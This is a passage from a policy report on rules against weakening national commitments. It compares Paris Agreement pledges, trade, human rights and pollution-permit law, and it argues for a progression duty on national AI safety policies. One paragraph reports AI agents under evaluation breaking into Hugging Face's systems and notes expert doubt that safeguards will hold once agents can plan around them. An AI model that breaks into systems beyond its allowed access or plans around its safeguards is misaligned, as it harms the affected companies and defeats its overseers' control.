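*The US and the Paris Agreement* (2017) sets out the opposing case. It reads "maintain" as also requiring a party to preserve the ambition of its pledge for the whole cycle. This is a duty of conduct, so a government must keep trying but need not succeed. The essay traces the drafting back to the negotiating text agreed in Geneva, which had separate provisions for raising and lowering pledges. The proposed grounds for lowering a pledge included natural disasters and a lack of international support, but no proposal mentioned a change in domestic politics. Parties could not agree on any of them, so the final treaty has no provision on lowering pledges.

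That negotiating history supports neither side as strongly as each claims, because negotiators rejected a ban but also failed to agree on permission. The essay concedes that the omission could be read either way, and relies more on the treaty's purpose and the risk that other countries would copy the United States.

*Can the US legally weaken its Paris Agreement climate pledge?* (Church, 2017) takes a middle position, arguing that "with a view to" restricts a government's reasons for changing its pledge. On this reading, a developing country could temporarily slow its emissions cuts if its original plan had become unsustainable, because this might protect its long-term progress, but a government that lowered its target to create coal jobs would breach the treaty. This test would distinguish hardship from a change of political preference, but it requires someone to establish a government's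 motives, and no body under the Paris Agreement has that power.

Even the architects of the treaty disagreed about whether a country could weaken its pledge. Todd Stern, the chief American negotiator, said that his team had secured language that let countries move in either direction. Laurence Tubiana, his French counterpart, told a reporter that the text was "very clear" and ruled out going backwards. She then clarified on Twitter that the obligation was political, not legal (Chemnick 2017, *Pact architect says 'text is very clear'*).

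The Court's 2025 opinion has strengthened the case against lowering a pledge. A government that weakens its target because it doubts climate science can hardly claim to be doing its utmost. But the opinion does not settle every point, because its requirement that pledges become more demanding "every five years" applies from one round to the next, while Article 4.11 covers changes between rounds.

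A government could also avoid the dispute with a pledge that was only nominally stronger. One diplomat from a developing country suggested to Chemnick that Trump withdraw the 2025 target and promise a cut of perhaps 28.5% by 2030. That would have been half a percentage point above the old range, with five more years to reach it.

### Keeping the pledge and dropping the policies

A government can repeal its climate policies without submitting a new pledge or notifying the UN. In 2017 C2ES argued that this did not breach the Paris Agreement, because Article 4.2 requires parties to take domestic measures but not to keep any particular one. The International Court of Justice has since held that parties must make "best efforts" to achieve their pledges. A government can still replace one policy with another, but a repeal that left its target out of reach would now be harder to defend.

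In November 2026, Climate Action Tracker named Canada and New Zealand, alongside the United States, as countries rolling back climate action. Canada's rollback began under Mark Carney, a new prime minister from the same party as his predecessor. He ended the carbon charge on consumers' fuel from April 2025 but kept carbon pricing for industry. That September, his government waived the requirement that 20% of new cars sold in 2026 be zero-emission. That November, it agreed with the oil-producing province of Alberta to drop a planned cap on oil and gas emissions and to suspend clean electricity rules there. In return, Alberta agreed to a higher industrial carbon price.

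Canada's 2030 pledge stayed the same, although den Elzen and colleagues projected that the country's policies would leave its emissions 132 million tonnes above the pledged level.

The New Zealand government that took office in November 2023 ended a subsidy for cleaner cars that December. It reversed a ban on new offshore oil and gas exploration in 2025 and ruled out a tax on methane from farming, the country's largest source of emissions. It also lowered the legal target for cutting methane by 2050 from 24–47% to 14–24% below the 2017 level. Then it proposed that limits in the national emissions trading scheme no longer have to match the country's NDC. New Zealand left its pledge of a 50% cut by 2030 in place, and its new pledge of 51–55% by 2035 looks like a small progression.

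New Zealand would therefore pass a progression test, but the test would not detect most of what changed. Reviewers would have to compare the policies behind each pledge as well as its headline figure.

### Do stricter rules drive governments out?

The negotiators who opposed a ban on weaker pledges thought it might push governments to leave. Their argument applies only to governments that would otherwise have lowered their pledges, because the ban does not change the choice of those that are content to keep their targets or determined to leave anyway.

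Events in the White House in 2017 fit the argument quite well. According to Chemnick, the White House counsel, Don McGahn, reversed his earlier opinion just before senior officials met to discuss the treaty, and concluded that the United States could not reduce its commitment. This gave an advantage to those who wanted to leave. They feared that campaigners would cite the pledge in American courts to challenge the repeal of environmental rules. Goldhaber, in *US withdrawal from Paris Agreement sparks debate over legal ramifications*, quotes Trump's warning of "massive legal liability if we stay in".

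But the legal argument may have been a pretext, even if it helped one side win the debate in 2017. Trump had promised during his campaign to cancel the agreement, and Alex Hanafi of the Environmental Defense Fund accused opponents of Paris of stoking the controversy to get him to withdraw. The later withdrawals also suggest a pretext, since the United States left without a strict rule in place. Trump ordered the second exit from Paris on his first day back in office, six months before the Court called progression a duty. He then left the climate convention, which has no progression clause and no binding emission targets.

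Canada's departure from Kyoto is better evidence that strict obligations can drive a government out. But Canada was escaping a fixed target with a penalty for missing it, so its experience is of little use in judging a rule that lets each government choose its own starting level.

A computer model helps to show what is at stake. Sælen, Hovi and colleagues, in *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement* (2020), simulated 162 parties that respond to one another's pledges. In simplified form, each party sets its pledge as follows:

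pledge = own willingness + r × (others' credible promises + others' past cuts) ÷ 2

The number r measures how strongly a party reciprocates. Suppose a party has r = 0.5 and would cut emissions by 5 points unprompted. If others have delivered cuts of 4 points and credibly promise 6, it pledges 7.5 points. If both of those figures are 2 points lower, it pledges 6.5.

Sælen and colleagues ran the model with and without a rule that no pledge may be weaker than the last. They call this "progression", but in this report's terms it is a no-backsliding rule. The table gives the percentage of simulations that kept emissions within the larger of two budgets for limiting warming to 2°C.

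| American participation | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in | 0.64% | 0.47% |
| Out for one presidential term | 0.33% | 0.23% |
| Out for two terms | 0.12% | 0.08% |

The rule helped in every case, but the harm from US withdrawal was larger than the rule's benefit. A two-term absence cut the share of successful simulations by about four-fifths, with or without the rule. Much of the harm came through other countries. From about 2040, the absence affected their emissions more than America's own.

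The researchers imposed the withdrawal, so the model cannot show whether the rule would cause one, but it does allow a rough estimate of how large that risk would have to be to outweigh the benefit. Suppose the United States would certainly stay without the rule, but would leave for two terms with probability p if the rule applied. The risk cancels the benefit when 0.64(1 − p) + 0.12p = 0.47, or p is about 33%. For a one-term exit, the figure is about 55%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the researchers did not know how likely each simulation was, but they suggest that a small added risk of exit would not be enough reason to reject the rule.

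The model also assumes that countries follow one another, and so far the evidence for that is weak. Sælen and colleagues cite a 2018 study that named Turkey, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia as likely candidates to defect. None of them left, and Turkey ratified the treaty in 2021. ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)* noted in January 2026 that the United States was still the only country to have withdrawn. *United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement* had argued that other countries' pledges would hold because domestic politics drives them.

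Countries can also follow a withdrawal by doing less, without leaving themselves. In January 2026 the UN climate chief, Simon Stiell, said in *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (UN Climate Change, 2026) that all other nations were "stepping forward together". Argentina soon became an exception. Its president, Javier Milei, an ally of Trump, had recalled the country's negotiators from the 2024 climate conference, which raised fears that it would leave the Paris Agreement. It stayed, but *Falta de ambición* (Avramow, 2026) reports that its new pledge, submitted two years late, loosens the limit on emissions.

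Enerdata's *Argentina's NDC 3.0 caps net emissions at 375 MtCO2eq* (2026) gives the new limit as 375 million tonnes for both 2030 and 2035. The 2021 pledge had allowed 349 million in 2030, so the limit rose by about 7% if both figures use the same accounting. The negotiators who wanted flexibility had this kind of case in mind, where a reluctant government weakens its pledge instead of leaving. Nobody knows whether Argentina would have left if it had believed it could not weaken its pledge.

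### Executive Order 14110

American AI policy has changed even more abruptly. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to require developers of the largest AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. The order also directed federal agencies to write guidance on testing AI and to manage the risks of their own AI use.

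Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and told agencies to review everything they had done under the revoked order. The reporting requirement lapsed before the Commerce Department had finished a regulation, proposed in September 2024, to establish regular reporting. The AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept a role for it in evaluating national security risks.

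Suppose the United States had belonged to an AI agreement modelled on Paris, with the order as its first pledge. The new administration would have had to explain how its replacement went further, and other governments could have objected if it did not. Under a rule like Article 28, the country could not have given notice to leave until three years after joining, so foreign governments and companies would have had some warning.

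None of this would have kept the order in force at home. An executive order rests on powers that the next president also holds, so that president can revoke it with a signature. C2ES expected American courts to find that the Paris Agreement had no direct force in domestic law, and the same might well have been true of an AI agreement. A five-year cycle would also have left a long gap between the revocation and the next compulsory pledge. The duty could have made revocation more damaging diplomatically, but only domestic law could have stopped companies' reporting from lapsing.

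### Devices that outlast governments

A statute is harder to undo than an executive order because a legislature has to vote. How much harder depends on who controls the legislature. New Zealand's government needed an act of parliament to weaken its methane target, but it had enough votes to pass one. In the United States, Congress passed large tax credits for clean energy in 2022 and cut many of them back in 2025, after the other party had won control.

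In 2007 Canada's opposition parties passed a law that required the government to plan for meeting its Kyoto target. The government did not comply, and a federal court ruled that this was a matter for parliament, not judges. A new Conservative majority repealed the law in 2012.

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 has lasted longer. It passed with support from all the main parties, and courts have twice ordered ministers to rewrite inadequate plans under it. Cross-party support has since weakened, and the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Act.

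Notice periods, by contrast, delay a decision without requiring anyone else's approval. Climate Strategies' *Assessing the US retreat from the Paris Agreement* observed that the long wait before the first American exit made it uncertain and weakened its immediate signal to other countries. The second exit took only one year's notice, which ended with three years of Trump's term remaining. A notice period can reliably give voters a chance to reverse a withdrawal only if it lasts beyond the next election, which for a newly elected American president means about four years. But a long period may discourage governments from joining, and it does not protect domestic policies in the meantime. Trade law goes further than delay, because a state that withdraws a concession may owe its partners compensation.

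Independent agencies can keep expertise and enforcement out of a new government's control if they have their own legal powers. New Zealand's Climate Change Commission could only advise. It recommended a stronger methane target in 2024, but the government chose a weaker one. Stronger legal protection can also fail. In March 2025, Trump dismissed two members of the US Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for specific causes such as neglect of duty.

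The AI reporting requirement would probably have been most durable as a statute that obliged companies to report and gave an agency the power to enforce it. Trump could still have appointed new agency leaders and asked them to enforce it less, but he would have needed Congress to end the obligation.

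## How other laws define weakening and when they allow it

The Paris Agreement does not define a weaker pledge or list circumstances that would excuse one. Lawmakers in other fields have had to deal with both points when writing rules against backsliding on tariffs, factory permits and welfare budgets. Five of these rules are useful comparisons. Unlike Article 4.3, none requires a stronger commitment at fixed intervals, so they mainly show how to identify a step backwards and what to do about it.

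### Tariff ceilings

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, each member has a schedule listing the highest tariffs, called bindings, that it may charge on particular goods. Article II, set out in the WTO's *Article II Schedules of Concessions*, requires a member to give imports "treatment no less favourable" than its schedule provides.

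A country that has bound its tariff on bicycles at 25% but charges 10% can therefore move to 20% without asking anyone. Charging 30% would be a breach. Cutting the tariff to 5% does not lower the ceiling, so a government can try a lower tariff without committing to it. Many governments also set their ceilings well above the tariffs they charge. India's ceilings average about 50%, roughly three times what it charges.

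A government that wants to raise a tariff ceiling must use Article XXVIII. According to the WTO's *Article XXVIII Modification of Schedules*, it can do so every three years, between those dates if it reserved the right beforehand, or in special circumstances if the other members permit it. The government negotiates with the country that originally obtained the ceiling and with the main supplier. It also consults other countries with a substantial interest, which in practice has meant a share of about a tenth of the import market. It usually offers lower tariffs on other goods as compensation.

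If the talks fail, the government can normally raise the ceiling anyway. The affected exporters then have six months to withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions" of their own. They need no permission, but the withdrawal is meant to restore the balance rather than punish.

For some changes, the rules include a formula for compensation. Suppose a country replaces unlimited duty-free imports with a duty-free quota of 80 units, after importing 96, 100 and 104 units in the last three years. Negotiators estimate future trade in two ways and use the larger result. The first estimate adds 10% to the three-year average, or the average annual growth rate of imports if that is higher, which here gives 110 units. The second adds 10% to the latest year's imports, which gives 114.4. Compensation is based on 114.4 − 80 = 34.4 units, although imports would fall by only 24 units from the latest year.

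Governments have used the procedure often, making 275 requests up to January 1995. The WTO's *Factual Report on the Status of Renegotiations under Article XXVIII* (2026) counts 58 renegotiations since then. Most are small, such as El Salvador's 2007 request covering two types of chicken meat. Ukraine asked to reopen 371 tariff lines in 2012, but 30 members claimed an interest and Ukraine withdrew the request two years later.

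Three older disputes show where the difficulties arise:

- In 1963 a panel had to value the American poultry exports affected when the European Economic Community removed its tariff ceilings. West Germany had restricted imports, so the panel estimated what Americans would have sold in an open market, using their share of the Swiss market as a guide. It arrived at $26 million. The United States retaliated with higher tariffs on several goods, including a 25% tariff on light trucks that lasted for more than sixty years.
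- In 1978 a panel examined the Community's change from a zinc duty charged by quantity to one of 3.5% of the value. The old duty had been equivalent to 2.64%, so the change was an increase. Canada was entitled to retaliate but had gone too far, because it had matched the value of its entire zinc trade with the Community and not the damage from the increase. The panel considered the correct amount too complex to calculate.
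- In 1984 a panel found that the Community had broken Article II by cutting a duty-free quota for newsprint from 1.5 million tonnes to 500,000 on its own authority. But some suppliers no longer needed the quota, so the panel thought the Community could negotiate a smaller one without paying compensation. The breach lay in skipping the negotiation.

In a much larger test of the procedure, the EU notified the WTO in 2025 that it wanted to renegotiate its ceilings on 303 steel tariff lines. Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, reports that the EU proposed raising the ceilings from 0 to 50%. EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber, explains that since 1 July 2026 the EU has admitted 18.3 million tonnes a year duty-free and charged 50% on the rest. How that quota is divided among exporting countries reflects deals reached in the Article XXVIII talks.

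Britain introduced a similar regime on the same day, this time with the EU as an affected exporter. According to MLex's *European Commission seeks mandate for UK steel tariff compensation talks* (2026), the EU has the right to negotiate over 373 of the 388 affected British tariff lines.

The European Commission holds that raising a tariff ceiling is lawful but may entitle others to compensation or retaliation, according to Eurometal's *EU puts steel pact ball in Trump's court*. China accepts that the procedure can serve as a safety valve, but Kanth reports that in May 2026 China asked whether a member may raise any number of tariffs to any level and whether there should be criteria for adequate compensation. Members have used the procedure for almost seventy years and still disagree about how to set compensation.

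### Ratchets in investment and services agreements

A tariff binding stays where it is when a government lowers its tariff, but under some newer trade agreements each liberalisation becomes the new minimum level of openness.

One example is the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States left in 2017 but whose other eleven countries kept most of the text in a successor agreement. The investment chapter, published in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, requires governments to treat foreign investors at least as well as their own. Each government lists its existing laws that do not comply. Article 9.12 lets it keep and amend those laws, as long as an amendment does not make them less compatible with the chapter than they were "immediately before the amendment". The services chapter has a similar clause.

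Suppose a country lists a law that limits foreign ownership of telephone companies to 49%, and later raises the limit to 75%. Under the ratchet, it cannot then lower the limit, even to 74%. If the agreement protected only the level at the date of signature, the country could return to 49%.

A government can escape the ratchet by putting a sector on a second list, where it remains free to introduce new restrictions. But it has to foresee the need when it negotiates the agreement. Vietnam obtained a different concession, a three-year delay before the ratchet applied to it.

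Arbitrators decide whether a government has broken the rule, and an investor can bring the claim itself and win compensation. In one case under the North American Free Trade Agreement, which used a similar list, Canada had listed a law on offshore oil production. In 2004 a regulator acting under that law began requiring minimum spending on local research, and Mobil and Murphy Oil challenged the requirement. In 2012 a majority of the tribunal found that it went beyond what the listing protected, and Canada later had to pay about C$17 million. The tribunal was interpreting the provision on rules made under a listed law, not the ratchet, but it also had to compare a new burden with an old one.

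### Deliberate retrogression in human rights law

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, requires each state to use the maximum of its available resources to progressively achieve rights such as health, housing and social security. This requirement is the closest of the five to the Paris idea of progression, although it sets no timetable.

In *General comment No. 3* (1990), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the independent experts who monitor the treaty on those rights, wrote that "deliberately retrogressive measures" would require the most careful consideration. A state would have to justify them fully, by reference to all the rights in the treaty and to the state's use of all its available resources. *Unwinding Retrogression* traces the whole doctrine to the single sentence that set out these requirements, which later readers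 often treated as a ban on backward steps. The sentence supports only a presumption against such steps, which a state can rebut.

The committee compares people's enjoyment of a right before and after a measure. This is easy when a government cuts every pension by 5%, but much harder when a health reform closes rural clinics and opens better city hospitals. The presumption does not solve this problem, but it requires the government to explain the measure once a step backwards seems likely.

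During the European debt crisis, the committee told states in more detail when cuts are acceptable. Its chair wrote in a May 2012 letter that cuts should be temporary, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory, and should protect a minimum level of each right.

The committee applied this approach in 2017 to a complaint by a family evicted from a rented room in Madrid. The regional authorities had sold public housing to investment companies while demand for it was rising. Spain pointed to its limited resources, but the committee found that Spain had not convincingly explained why the sale was necessary. The committee found a violation and recommended remedies, but could not enforce them.

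### Pollution permits in the United States

The Clean Water Act has the most detailed exceptions of the five. A factory or sewage works needs a permit to discharge pollutants into American waters, and it must renew the permit at least every five years. Section 402(o), printed in EPA's *Clean Water Act, Section 402*, generally prohibits limits "less stringent than the comparable effluent limitations in the previous permit".

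Part of the section deals with limits that officials set by their own judgment. If a later national guideline turns out to be more lenient, the factory must still keep to the stricter limit in its permit. Congress did, however, list exceptions. Officials may relax a limit if:

- the factory has changed substantially since they issued the permit;
- new information would have justified a weaker limit at the time;
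- they made a technical mistake or misread the law when they set a limit by judgment;
- events outside the factory's control make a weaker limit necessary, and no remedy is reasonably available;
- the factory qualifies for one of several specific permit modifications elsewhere in the Act;
- the factory installed the required equipment and ran it properly, but still could not meet the limit.

The exception for new information excludes revised regulations, guidance and test methods. A climate rule with the same exclusion would have caused difficulty for Brazil in 2020, because its higher baseline came largely from better methods of estimating past emissions.

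Even when an exception applies, officials can relax a limit only so far. Suppose an official limited a pollutant to 10 milligrams per litre, and a later national guideline allows 15. If a factory has installed the right equipment and run it properly but can only get down to 12, officials can raise its limit to 12. If it can only get down to 18, they cannot raise the limit above 15. They cannot raise the limit at all if the river would then fail its water quality standard.

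The agency that issues the permit, usually a state agency, decides first, after public notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The federal Environmental Protection Agency can block a state permit by objecting within 90 days. A factory that exceeds its limit faces civil or criminal penalties.

### The EU-UK clause on standards

When Britain left the EU's single market at the end of 2020, each side worried that the other would lower its standards to attract business. Article 391 of their Trade and Cooperation Agreement, reproduced in Travers Smith's *TCA level playing field provisions on environment and climate change*, bars either side from weakening its environmental or climate protection "in a manner affecting trade or investment". The baseline is the level of protection in place at the end of 2020, when the transition period ended, according to text quoted by 39 Essex Chambers, a group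 of barristers.

That level is fixed. For EU climate policy, it is the target named in the agreement, a 40% cut in emissions by 2030. The EU has since adopted a 55% target, but it could return to 40% without breaching this clause. Whether doing so would be consistent with its Paris pledge is a separate question.

A similar clause covers labour standards. *Protecting Workers' Rights using the EU-UK TCA* (Ortino 2022), a study for Britain's trade union federation, finds that a single breach can be enough for a case if the complaining side proves an effect on trade or investment. Such a case can lead to penalties.

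An effect on trade can be difficult to prove. In 2017 the United States lost a case against Guatemala under a Central American trade agreement, even though the panel accepted that Guatemala had failed to enforce labour court orders at several workplaces. The agreement required a sustained or recurring pattern, and the United States could show a competitive advantage from those failures at only one company. The EU-UK clauses require an effect on trade but not a pattern. No panel is known to have ruled on them by December 2026.

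The agreement also has "rebalancing" provisions, which let either side take measures of its own if significant differences in standards have a material effect on trade (Gluer, 2025, *The Level Playing Field and Determining Trade Impact under Trade Agreements*). A party that leaves its standards unchanged could therefore face a response if the other raises its standards, a situation that a no-backsliding rule does not cover.

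Mitchell and Munro, in *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections*, criticise clauses of this kind because they may not specify how to identify and measure a regression. The trade test does not solve this problem, though it reduces the number of disputes by excluding changes with no commercial effect, including some that may do serious environmental harm.

### The five rules compared

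| Rule | What is compared | Who decides | Main exceptions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT binding | Tariff charged and the state's own ceiling | Negotiators, then a WTO panel if there is a dispute | Renegotiation with compensation | Equivalent withdrawal by others after a renegotiation; authorised retaliation for an uncorrected breach |
| Trans-Pacific ratchet | Amended law and the law just before the amendment | Arbitrators | Sectors reserved in advance | Compensation for investors, or trade measures by another state |
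| Covenant on economic and social rights | Enjoyment of a right before and after a measure | UN expert committee | Full justification by the state | Findings and recommendations |
| Clean Water Act | New and previous permit limits | Permit agency, with federal oversight | Listed grounds, subject to absolute minimums | Blocked permit; penalties for excess discharges |
| EU-UK clause | Current protection and the level at the end of 2020 | Panel of experts | Changes that do not affect trade or investment | Recommendations, then possible trade penalties |

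The exceptions differ mainly in what a party has to prove.

| Type of exception | Example | What must be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Clean Water Act | The original limit rested on a mistake or on incomplete information |
| Inability | Clean Water Act; economic and social rights | Events, or a lack of resources, prevent compliance despite proper effort |
| Justification | Economic and social rights | The measure is necessary and proportionate |
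| Payment | GATT | No reason, but affected exporters receive compensation or may retaliate |
| Reservation | Trans-Pacific ratchet | The government listed the sector in advance |
| No relevant effect | EU-UK clause | Nothing, unless the complaining side proves an effect |

Unlike the other grounds for weakening a commitment, correction concerns whether the commitment was right when it was made. Only the Clean Water Act expressly lists this ground. A GATT member that set a tariff ceiling too low by mistake can still raise it, but must provide the same compensation as if the original ceiling had been correct.

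### Numbers, reasons and prices

Weakening is much easier to detect when a commitment is a single number. A duty of 30% clearly exceeds a ceiling of 25%, and 12 milligrams exceeds a limit of 10. But the zinc dispute arose because the Community changed the form of its duty, much as a government can change the baseline of a climate target. Even when a number shows that a commitment has weakened, it does not determine what should follow. In the poultry dispute, the tariff ceiling had plainly been lost, but the panel had difficulty estimating how much the loss cost the United States.

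Numerical comparisons also work best when each quantity is compared separately. The Clean Water Act compares limits for each pollutant, so a factory cannot offset more lead with less mercury. GATT negotiators can offset a higher tariff on steel with a lower one on wine because both sides can put a value on trade. However, there is no agreed way to weigh rural clinics against city hospitals.

When no single number measures a law's strength, lawmakers have often used a presumption, a duty to give reasons or a test of effects. The Trans-Pacific ratchet is a partial exception, because it covers many laws that have no such number, yet arbitrators can apply it without any of these devices. They only have to decide a fairly narrow question, which is whether the amendment treats foreign investors worse than before. A precise purpose can therefore partly replace a unit of measurement. It would help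 less with a reform that raised the limit on foreign ownership but also introduced a difficult licensing test.

The idea that enforceable rules must let parties back out of a commitment by giving something in return fits GATT best. Its founders first barred any change to tariff ceilings before 1951. They extended the freeze several times but also approved individual requests to renegotiate, and in 1955 they agreed on a more flexible procedure. The Trans-Pacific ratchet fits too, because a government that breaks it may have to compensate investors. The human rights rule is also consistent with the idea, because it is weakly enforced and a state that steps back has to justify doing so but does not have to pay.

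The Clean Water Act is an exception because it is enforceable but does not let factories buy weaker limits. Congress could impose this ban because a factory cannot leave American jurisdiction and keep discharging into the same river. Countries can leave treaties, so negotiators have more reason to offer them a lawful way to do less.

Compensation also works only if it reaches those who were harmed. Under GATT, it goes to exporters with a large enough share of the market, and smaller ones may get nothing. The problem would be worse when a country weakens its climate pledge, because the harm would reach every country and fall most heavily on some that trade very little with it.

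## The case for a progression duty on national AI safety policies

Governments have signed many joint statements on AI safety since 2023, but none of the main ones requires a country's next policy to go further than its last. No such duty is in force anywhere, so the case for one depends on general arguments and on what has happened to AI rules so far.

### What governments have promised

At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks. EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits* lists 27 countries and the EU for the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and 58 countries for the one in Paris in February 2025, whose statement the United States and Britain did not sign. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, backed a declaration that contained no concrete commitments, according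 to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calling the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises".

The more specific summit promises came from companies. In Seoul, AI developers agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models (the most capable ones) and to publish, by February 2025, plans for handling severe risks. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* cites a civil-society tracker in which six firms had fully kept these promises, four had partly kept them and six had fallen short. In late 2026, developers made further voluntary pledges in Britain, called the Dumfries House Principles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier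 model developers*).

Governments went somewhat further that autumn. In September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asking for mandatory testing before release. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with tools that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities". That phrase is close to progression, but it applies to shared testing tools. The signatories also promised strict compliance with national safety standards, which each government sets for itself and could lower. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's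 Paris Call*). Neither the United States nor China signed either text.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, has drafted a binding AI treaty, but it is not yet in force. Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, of which only the EU had ratified. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* reports that the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The treaty sets a common baseline for protecting human rights but does not require parties to keep raising it.

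Under the Hiroshima process, the G7 group of rich democracies has a code of conduct for AI developers and a framework for companies to report how they apply it. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that the framework was updated in May 2026 as scheduled, but that the G7 leaders did not mention the process in June. The reports come from companies, so they are little help in judging whether a government's policy has advanced.

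The United Nations has two newer bodies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, set up to discuss cooperation and share practices, first met in Geneva in July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027. The other body is a scientific panel of 40 experts that assesses the evidence, and its co-chairs deliberately make no policy recommendations.

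The United States and China have also made agreements directly with each other. Wu's *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

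### Proposals for an AI version of the Paris Agreement

Several writers have suggested borrowing from the Paris Agreement, but none is known to have proposed that each country's new AI pledge go further than its last.

Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, comes closest to proposing a progression duty in her 2026 essay *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations. She wants to combine the voluntary commitments and regular updates of climate diplomacy with the testing and verification used in nuclear control. Her agreement would include common definitions, thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reporting and independent testing of risky systems. Each would be "regularly reviewed and strengthened over time".

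Those elements are mostly shared rules, so the parties would raise a common standard. Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement instead compares each country's new pledge with its previous one. Palacio also mentions "evolving commitments" by states, but does not say whether one state could weaken its own while the common standard rises.

Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* is more doubtful. It says climate pledges are designed to grow stronger over time, but warns that governments can set weak ones because they expect no consequences. It proposes no progression duty for AI, and reports that most experts who compare the two fields would prefer a scientific monitoring body to a treaty.

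*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a single threshold for the computing power used to train a model. Developers who exceed it would face strict oversight. Countries would not write their own pledges under this plan, so a progression clause would have nothing to compare.

### Fixed rules and fast-moving capabilities

As AI systems become more capable, a country has to tighten its safety rules just to keep the same level of protection. Suppose its required tests catch 90% of dangerous actions by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. If agents attempt 100 such actions a year, 10 get through. If more capable agents attempt 300, the same tests let 30 through, and they would have to catch almost 97% to keep the number at 10.

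AI capabilities are growing fast enough for this to matter within a single government's term. Tanner and colleagues report the UN panel's finding that the capacity of AI agents on software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. In summer 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) announced the panel's brief on the breach. The panel concluded that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities and left open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

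This is a good argument for updating rules often, but a weaker one for only ever tightening them, because new evidence may also show that a requirement is useless. Unlike a simple duty to update, a progression duty bars a government from using the review to loosen its rules.

### Pressure to loosen

Several such occasions have arisen recently. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, although the Act's transparency rules took effect on schedule in August. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in 2025, had made reporting compulsory.

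Competition is a plausible cause of these changes, and the EU warned of a race to the bottom at the Geneva dialogue. But governments can also loosen rules for other reasons, such as believing the rules are unworkable. The American order could pass a progression test if reviewers compared it with US policy just after the revocation, much as Brazil's later climate pledges passed when compared with its weakened one.

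A progression duty would give each government some assurance that the others will not loosen their rules. A government with strict rules worries that developers will move to a country with laxer ones, or that its own firms will fall behind. It has less to fear if its rivals have made the same promise, and its ministers have a reason to refuse when companies ask for relief.

The main drawback is the ratchet effect. Governments writing their first AI pledges would already know that later ones had to go further, unlike most governments in the first climate round, so they could deliberately start low.

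### Agreeing on a direction

Governments disagree about how much to regulate AI. At the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

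A progression duty would let countries start from different policies. The EU could start from the AI Act, and the United States from voluntary access to AI models before release. A country with little AI industry might start with an office that collects incident reports. No country would have to accept another's system, so a progression duty would be easier to negotiate than a common standard.

Some evidence suggests that companies are moving in a shared direction. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Chinese developers' safety commitments closely resembled the Seoul commitments, although only one Chinese company had signed the Seoul text. In both sets, companies promise to test for severe threats and to be more open about what their models can do.

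The evidence is weaker among governments. A duty to keep strengthening AI policy assumes that stricter policy is desirable, and the Trump administration rejects that as a general principle. It might accept a narrower duty, such as one to report more incidents, since it has already agreed to an incident channel with China.

### Differences from climate change

AI policies have no common unit like the tonne of greenhouse gas, so comparing them takes more judgment. Several other differences from climate policy would affect who should join an agreement and what it could cover.

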